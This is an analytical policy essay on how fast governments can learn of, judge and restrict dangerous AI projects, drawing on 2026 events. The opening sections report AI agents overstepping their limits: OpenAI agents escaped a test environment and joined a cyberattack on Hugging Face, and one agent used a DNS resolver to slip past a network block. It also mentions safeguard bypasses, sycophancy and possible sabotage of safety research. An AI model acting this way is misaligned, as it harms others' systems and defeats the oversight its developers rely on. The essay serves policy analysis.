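Outsiders can still notice an unreleased model if it acts outside the company. In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and moved to stop it. It paused training for two weeks from late July but did not announce the pause until 18 August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

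A smaller escape followed on Sunday 20 September. OpenAI had given an agent a search task with a stored copy of the web and no live internet connection. The agent found it could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it first stopped the affected training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

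The public learned of the escape and the pause on Friday 25 September, five days after the incident. OpenAI may have told some officials earlier. Condon reports that the company had warned federal agencies about separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites, but gives no date for those warnings.

Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an 11-day suspension, which would have begun on the day of the escape. Condon says the decision to halt development came on the Friday, which would make the wider pause about six days long. Either way, a government that wanted a say in the terms for restarting had less than a week after the public announcement.

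Outsiders found some evidence themselves. Kahn notes that earlier that week the research firm Transluce had reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either finding when the two reporters wrote.

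Five days is short compared with the eight and a half months that news of fission took to reach Roosevelt. But OpenAI chose when to publish, and these incidents were unusually easy to see because the agents affected other people's computers. A model that stayed inside the company and made the company's research ten times as fast would leave no such traces.

### What companies have to report, and when

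Current reporting laws give companies deadlines of hours or days. The table lists the California and New York rules as enacted, and the deadlines in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | Most escapes that injure nobody, and new abilities that have not yet caused an incident |
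| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | New abilities that have not yet caused an incident |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved | Companies that have not signed, and probably models used only inside a company |

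The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The code, which companies sign voluntarily, sets those deadlines.

September's escape shows how little these deadlines might help. A fifteen-day deadline counted from 20 September would have expired on 5 October, four days after OpenAI resumed training. The California deadline probably did not apply anyway. SB 53 covers incidents that injure people or cause harm on a catastrophic scale, and models that deceive their developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that got through a gap in a network filter to ask a chatbot questions would be hard to fit into any of these categories.

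Two other duties come closer to covering the blind spot because they apply even without an accident. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's compute threshold or the company learns that it will. But the European notice reveals the model's size, not its abilities, and a two-month takeoff could begin and end between two of California's quarterly summaries.

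These reports also go to a state emergency office in California and to the European Commission. Neither arrangement guarantees that an American president or the leader of a third country will hear about them, and a billionaire has no right to see them.

Companies may not comply fully either. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

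### Having information and believing it

In the historical cases, leaders more often had the information without acting on it than lacked it altogether. Stalin and Eisenhower both had years of warning. Truman is the clearest exception, because his colleagues deliberately kept him uninformed.

The events of September 2026 mostly fit this pattern. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* describes an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical "warning shot", and OpenAI had by then reported two such escapes. Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that week to share information on AI dangers. But Condon reports that Trump thought fears about AI were overblown and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. A reporting deadline would not have changed his position. He may even have accepted that the danger was real but considered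 losing to China worse.

The historical record probably exaggerates how often leaders fail to act because they disbelieve a warning, since archives preserve the warnings leaders dismissed but not the ones that never reached them. The historical cases also all unfolded over years, which gave the information time to spread. The same would be true of AI in a slow takeoff, and the main obstacle would again be persuading people. In a fast takeoff inside one company, the decisive evidence might exist only on that company's computers for weeks, so even a president who was ready to believe it would not see it.

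## How long it takes to gain enough expertise to judge

A leader who takes a warning about AI seriously still has to find out whether it is right. With the atomic bomb, this took the American government about 24 months. To judge an AI project from outside, a leader can hire a team, borrow other people's experts or ask an AI model for advice. These options differ greatly in speed and in how much the leader can trust the answer.

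### What an outsider has to judge

The outsider has to judge whether a model can do what someone claims, how dangerous that would be, and whether a proposed remedy would work, none of which requires the ability to build a model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) makes a comparison with cars. American road-safety officials crash cars with dummies inside and publish the results, and they don't need to know how to run a car factory to do that. Testing a model also takes much less hardware than training one. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal for a larger US testing office, cites an estimate that a secure cluster for testing frontier models would need 128 to 512 chips. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

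Claims about capability are the easiest to check, because an official can set the model a task and look at the result, but doing this well takes skill. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that a model's performance depends increasingly on the software around it, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up that works best. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved the problem or merely tried every possible answer. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers missed the right set-up.

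Judging whether a model is dangerous takes knowledge of the world as well as of the model. Whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon depends on what else the novice would need, so the testers have to include biologists, and some of the relevant information is secret. Even then, the results may be inconclusive. After evaluations in 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would give novices this kind of help, and it added safeguards. A minister given such a result has to decide how much risk to accept, and technical training can't settle that question.

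Remedies are the hardest to judge. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's office for testing frontier models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A government cannot fix this by hiring more reviewers, because the evidence they would need does not exist yet.

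### How Britain built a team

The British government announced an AI taskforce in spring 2023, with an initial £100 million. The government gave it delegated authority modelled on that of the country's Vaccine Taskforce and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, reporting directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

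When Hogarth arrived in June, the responsible department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its research team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023) put the total at 150 years at the end of October. However, these totals measure recruitment rather than results, and the team had not yet begun testing models before their release. That testing had begun by 5 February 2024, when the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported 23 new researchers. By May, the AI Security Institute (2024) had more than 30 technical researchers.

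Britain went from almost no expertise to testing unreleased models in about eight months, under unusually good conditions. The prime minister wanted it to happen, the leading companies had already promised access to their models, and an international summit in November set a deadline. A senior official from the prime minister's office ran the team, and Hogarth praised his "'General Groves' energy", after the general who ran the Manhattan Project.

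Eight months is still long compared with a fast takeoff. In the invented case used earlier, the outsider spent two months judging, and a restriction took effect after eight months, inside a twelve-month window. If judging takes eight months instead, the restriction takes effect after fourteen months, which is too late. With a 26-month takeoff and a 36-month window, the same delay would do little harm. A government in an emergency might recruit faster than Britain did in 2023, but the people it wanted would probably also be busier.

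AISI has grown a lot since then. In mid-2026 it had almost six times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK government promised AISI another £120 million in October (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). AISI also finds vulnerabilities that companies miss. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several that AISI found and none from CAISI.

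Burnham, who has no technical background in AI, could draw on all this in November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies "over recent days". He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, and on the Monday he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The consultation took only days because he could consult an institute that Britain had already taken more than three years to build. Even so, AISI was "highly uncertain" about its conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

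### How the American office lost ground

The US government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the same year as Britain. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. The following month, the White House's AI Action Plan gave it many tasks, including testing whether models could help with biological weapons and studying Chinese AI.

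CAISI had too few resources for everything on the list. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and a loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) put its full-time staff at 20 to 30. No statute establishes the office, so a president can reshape it at will, and companies submit their models to it voluntarily.

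In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also acting director. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that month's decisions about Anthropic's models. The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). At the end of September its careers page listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

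Federal pay makes recruitment harder. Mahmood reports that ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, and total pay including bonuses at $250,600 for most staff, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. Some star researchers get offers many times larger. Recruits from industry may also have to sell shares in their former employers, which could mean giving up large gains when those companies are growing quickly. Agencies can skip some slow hiring rules for AI jobs until 2028, but this only helps once suitable people have applied.

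Pay probably isn't the main reason the two countries' offices have diverged. The British taskforce's hardest problem was also persuading leading researchers to join the government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, but it recruited them. CAISI still employs Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Researchers will accept lower pay for work that matters, but they have less reason to join an office that loses directors within days and cannot publish its findings.

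These pay limits don't apply to a billionaire. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, so a private team of 30 would cost around $10.5 million a year at the same rate. A billionaire could easily pay several times that. But money doesn't guarantee access, because no company has to let a private citizen's team test an unreleased model.

### Borrowing experts

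A government can borrow experts faster than it can hire them, and the British taskforce did both at once. Within eleven weeks it had an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and Christiano, a contract-style partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits, and help from ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two founders of another non-profit joined on secondment, working for the government temporarily without leaving their organisation. By the end of October the taskforce had eleven partner organisations.

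The US government has similar tools. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies temporarily take staff from universities and non-profits and share the cost. "Special government employees" can work up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. In December 2025 the government announced the US Tech Force, which places groups of 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Few of those people will have worked on frontier models, but they could help an agency understand advice from those who have.

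An outsider can get a first opinion even faster by calling the company. The heads of the leading laboratories will take a call from a prime minister, and probably from a billionaire. They also know things about their unreleased models that no outside expert can. Relying on them is risky because they have a lot of money at stake in the answer.

### Which expert to trust

A leader needs nearly as much expertise to tell which expert is right as to do without experts. Muehlhauser's simple rule of looking for Nobel Prize winners fails with Enrico Fermi, who had already won the prize when he doubted that a chain reaction was possible. A detailed and confident presentation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The MAUD report persuaded Vannevar Bush even though its cost estimates were badly wrong.

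An expert's incentives are a weaker guide to whether to trust them than they may seem. When the head of an AI company warns that its next model could be dangerous, the warning seems to go against the speaker's own interest because it invites regulation, but it also gives investors reason to think the model is powerful. Critics outside the companies have interests too, such as protecting a reputation built on earlier predictions or pleasing a donor who already holds a view.

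Governments try to deal with the problem through conflict-of-interest rules, which lose them some expertise. Making recruits sell their shares removes one source of bias but deters the people who know most. Letting recruits keep a private job for the other 235 days of the year attracts these experts but leaves the bias in place. Distrust can also lead a government to remove an expert. Collin Burns understood frontier models because he had worked at Anthropic, and according to Transformer, the administration's antipathy towards the company was part of the reason for his removal.

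In practice, whoever is closest to the leader may win the argument. Transformer describes American policy on frontier models in 2026 as the result of a contest for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the government's own technical office played little part. In October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Four officials lead it, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

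A non-expert can still improve the odds of judging correctly, for example by asking company staff only for what they have observed, such as test results and incident records, and asking people with no stake in the company what it means. Agreement between people with opposed interests is stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues. An adviser who predicts what will happen by specific dates builds a record that anyone can check, but this takes months and is of little use in an emergency.

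For that reason it helps to choose advisers before they are needed. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the British prime minister's AI adviser at the same time, and in September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). A prime minister who has worked with someone for months has at least some basis for trusting them when there is only a weekend to decide. But closeness can also raise doubts about an adviser's independence. ABC News reports that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that their findings could change to suit the technology industry, while others expect the office to gain prominence and perhaps money.

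### Asking an AI model

AI models are by far the quickest source of advice. An official can give one a long safety report and, within minutes, have a plain summary, a list of claims that lack evidence and a set of questions for the company. A model with access to a computer can also write and run simple tests. Models have the technical skill for this. The AI Security Institute found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out one of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. Using a model is a large improvement for a minister who would otherwise wait three weeks for a briefing, and it costs almost nothing.

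The problem with an AI adviser is that it is the product under review, or a closely related one. Its maker decides what it learns to say about AI risk, regulation and rival companies. Vaintrob (2025) warns in *The AI Adoption Gap* that officials could come to rely on systems that someone has shaped, in ways that are hard to detect, to advance a particular agenda. If officials worry that a model may deceive people, its own assurances are very weak evidence that it is honest. AISI has started to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and that possibility is a good reason not to let a model evaluate its own successor unsupervised.

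Honest models can mislead too. They tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear, and AISI found in April 2026 that the amount depends on how users phrase their input. A minister who writes that fears about a company are surely exaggerated may get a more soothing reply than one who asks a neutral question. Conversational AI can also be persuasive, and AISI has run large experiments to study how it persuades people. A public model also has no information about what its developer has in the laboratory unless someone supplies it.

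An official can reduce these problems by putting the same neutral question to models from several companies, or by running an open-weight model on government computers. Open models are also only months behind closed ones on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, so the loss in quality would be modest. Models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes. Officials can use models most safely for work that a person can check, such as finding the page where a company's claim fails, rather than for the final judgement.

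### Why governments are slow to use AI

Officials can only get this help if their employer lets them use good models. Vaintrob, writing for Forethought in April 2025, argued that the US government was falling behind companies in using AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using it less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense held 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left the civilian agencies particularly weak. However, the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

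She blamed a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems, scattered data and legal requirements. Officials also have little incentive to try something new, since they get little reward if it works and take the blame if it fails. She expected the gap to grow, because a fixed delay matters more when progress speeds up. If an agency's tools are always a year behind a company's, the company's tools are twice as useful when usefulness doubles every year, and sixteen times as useful when it doubles every three months.

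Vaintrob favored faster adoption but warned that badly secured AI could give an attacker or a supplier control over government work, and that rapid adoption could frighten other countries into a race. She recommended simpler purchasing, better pay for technical staff, modern data systems and more testing. She also wanted preparations for two kinds of failure. If the government remained too weak to respond, independent auditors or institutions in other countries would have to take over some of its work. If it rushed to adopt AI after a crisis, standby teams of outside experts could join agencies and keep them from the worst mistakes.

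Events in 2026 fit much of this analysis. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 were much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. After their release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. IFP reports that weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

Mahmood found the old obstacles still in place in March 2026, even though he writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the Trump administration. Budget rules that separate research, purchasing and maintenance can hold up Pentagon software deals for months. Some agencies have delayed using AI agents for lack of clear security guidance. In 2025, when companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the military command for the Middle East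 acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's secret networks.

The Tech Force and the chief AI officers that agencies must now appoint are steps towards what Vaintrob recommended. These examples show that the causes she named have persisted, but not whether the overall gap has widened.

### Whether a small office is enough

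Supporters of CAISI mostly want to enlarge it. A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most House rules allowed when a committee considered the bill in June 2026. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. The table lists these alongside other proposals.

| Proposal | Cost per year | What it would provide |
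|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million, including a loan | 20 to 30 staff, voluntary testing |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Roughly the present work, with a basis in law |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing, more work on Chinese models |
| Mahmood | $50–100 million | A larger staff and quarterly reports to national security leaders |
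| IFP, full version | $84 million | All the tasks in the AI Action Plan |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | A larger office that would also oversee independent auditors |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff and a highly secure computing centre |

Even the most expensive of these would cost a tiny fraction of what OpenAI alone spends on compute. IFP points out that its full version costs about as much as one F-35 fighter, and that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of the government budget. Mahmood argues that a small office could have predicted today's shortage of electricity for data centres years ago by extending well-known trends. This is plausible, though the right trend is easier to pick out afterwards.

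Sceptics doubt that expertise without power achieves much. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned AISI's effectiveness and its reliance on voluntary testing (Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*). AISI said that its tests gave only a snapshot and did not certify any system as safe. Transformer doubts that CAISI could do its job even with AISI's budget, because neither federal agencies nor companies have to listen to it. AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers but has considerable influence, which suggests that a leader's willingness to listen can partly make up for missing legal powers.

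The Federation of American Scientists' proposal is meant to guarantee by law that warnings about AI reach the president. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings into the daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of national security officials. This would keep warnings from stopping with junior officials, but it could not make a president believe them. The director's organisation would also take at least 18 months to reach full capacity, partly because the secure computing centre takes so long to build.

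Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until some frightening event creates sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI". If Congress waits for such an event, the money will arrive after the window for action has already opened. The new staff would then need between eight months, as in Britain, and the proposal's 18 months before they could give the president much help.

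## How fast a government can stop or restrict a project

A leader who believes a project is dangerous still has to choose an action and wait for it to take effect. The US government went through both stages several times in 2026, mostly because of Anthropic's models. The government cut off users' access to one model three days after its release, but took 56 days to issue a voluntary testing scheme. None of its orders stopped anyone from training a new model.

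### From Mythos to the White House accord

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave only about 40 technology companies access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software first.

Officials first responded that same Tuesday (day 0). Azhar, Méndez and Thomas (2026) reported in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large American banks to make sure the banks were defending their systems. They could act this quickly partly because most of the bankers happened to be in Washington already for other meetings, and partly because a warning needs no legal authority.

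On day 10, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an anonymous Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, the matter had gone up to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and work out which claims were nonsense.

Writing rules took much longer. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. By May the plan was only a draft executive order under which companies could choose to give the government access to powerful models 90 days before release. Meanwhile, officials argued over who was in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported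 that Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was too slow to protect banks and critical infrastructure.

The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, day 44, but called it off at the last minute. CSIS attributes the cancellation to doubts among the president and his senior advisers and to opposition from technology executives. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* adds that it came after David Sacks got involved. Sacks was Trump's former AI czar and still advised him from outside the White House.

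Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June, day 56. It cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and kept the scheme voluntary. It also gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills. Most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so CSIS doubts that the order changed much in practice.

The next collective step came on 29 September, day 175, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord contained no dates, and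 the companies and the president's Super Intelligence Force did not agree on any until 3 December, day 240.

Each company is now due to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (day 268). Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

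Counting from Mythos may make the accord look slower than it was. OpenAI disclosed the second escape of its agents only four days before the signing, and the promised controls partly concern that kind of accident. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a commitment to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the companies still have until 97 days after that disclosure to hire an auditor, and a two-month takeoff would be over by then.

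### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both versions. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

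Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for every customer within hours. The company said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, explained the government's action to a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but such a letter doesn't require their approval, and no interagency review had taken place. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised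 concerns with the White House beforehand. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a committee member asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

Anthropic described a much weaker case, in which Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to help with software flaws when it should have refused. The company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials supplied only verbal evidence, and it called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the most worrying part of the Amazon report. Anthropic also said that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

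Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for other researchers to check, and Kessler offered no comparable detail. The company also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testing gave little reason to think there was an emergency.

Anthropic and the government spent the next eighteen days working on a fix. David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and get Fable back into general release as soon as possible (InfoQ (2026)). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June the government let selected American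 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government came out of the episode with Anthropic's promise of earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

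The order was quick because Amazon, which had the skill to test the model, supplied the warning, and because the department could act on its own authority. Anthropic could also control the servers that ran the model, and it obeyed. The order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do. It went along with the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not want to release models this way in the long run. He hoped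 for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI probably took it more seriously because a competitor had just lost its best product on a Friday evening. Kessler later told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had resisted the Defense Department in an earlier conflict. Its terms barred the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree.

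Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts, and no American company is known to have received it before. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

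Much of the paperwork came after the announcement. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion.

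Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts have disagreed ever since:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation and the government-wide ban, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the Pentagon's exclusion order under the other law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. The judges did not want to manage how the military obtains AI during a war.
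- On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).
- On 25 September the appeals court upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider measures have lost in court. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

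Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted on 2 March that the designation would not survive. Lin's ruling supports their prediction under the law that Hegseth seemed to be using at the time. They expected the 2018 act to require 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but the appeals court accepted immediate exclusion on urgent security grounds. Two specialists could not tell in advance which parts of a hurried order would stand, so a head of government is unlikely to do better.

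The Pentagon was also slow to carry out its own order. The 180-day deadline passed at the beginning of September, but the department was still moving classified work to other suppliers on 11 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it did not have to offer customers a replacement. The military took about seven months because it wanted to keep working while it changed models.

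### Quick orders, negotiated rules and statutes

In each of the year's quick orders, a single official used an existing power against a single company without first getting agreement from other agencies. Hegseth acted three days after his meeting with Amodei, and the Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release. Neither had to define what makes a model dangerous in general, and both orders were crude as a result. The Commerce Department's order cut off almost everyone to exclude foreigners, and Hegseth's began with a ban far wider than any court has accepted.

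Rules for a whole industry need definitions that several agencies and companies can accept. Each participant can delay the process or weaken the text, and in May and June they did both. The extra 12 days between the cancelled ceremony and the signed order mattered less than the change in content, which cut the government's time with each new model from 90 days to 30. Rules also apply equally to competitors and let them know in advance what officials expect, whereas in April 2026 no company could have known what test its next model had to pass.

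A statute is slower still because Congress has to pass it. Even with the urgency that followed Sputnik, the law that created NASA took almost ten months. But a statute can create powers that a president does not have, and it can survive a change of president. Anthropic objected to the June letter but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders.

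Officials could issue the quick orders within a week partly because Congress had passed the laws on export controls and supply-chain security years earlier, for other purposes. A legislature that wants a fast response to an AI emergency therefore has to grant the power beforehand. It could also specify what evidence an official needs and how soon a court must review the order, which would make the orders somewhat less crude without delaying them by months.

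In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected more rules on the release of frontier models.

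### Whether ignorance caused delay or error

A government that doesn't understand AI might act too late, or act quickly and do the wrong thing. In 2026, lack of expertise seems to have caused more error than delay.

The delays were mostly political. Bessent treated Mythos as urgent on the day Anthropic announced it, but the executive order was late because officials disagreed about who should lead and how strict to be, and because technology executives, who understood AI better than almost anyone in government, objected. A better-informed president might have dismissed their objections sooner or found them convincing.

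The June letter looks more like a mistake that expertise could have prevented. Before sending it, officials could have checked whether older models could reproduce the reported technique's results, as Anthropic did afterwards. Anyone familiar with online services could have told them that a company cannot sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality on a Friday evening. Officials may have known this and wanted a complete shutdown, but then the public explanation, that the order concerned foreign access, was incomplete.

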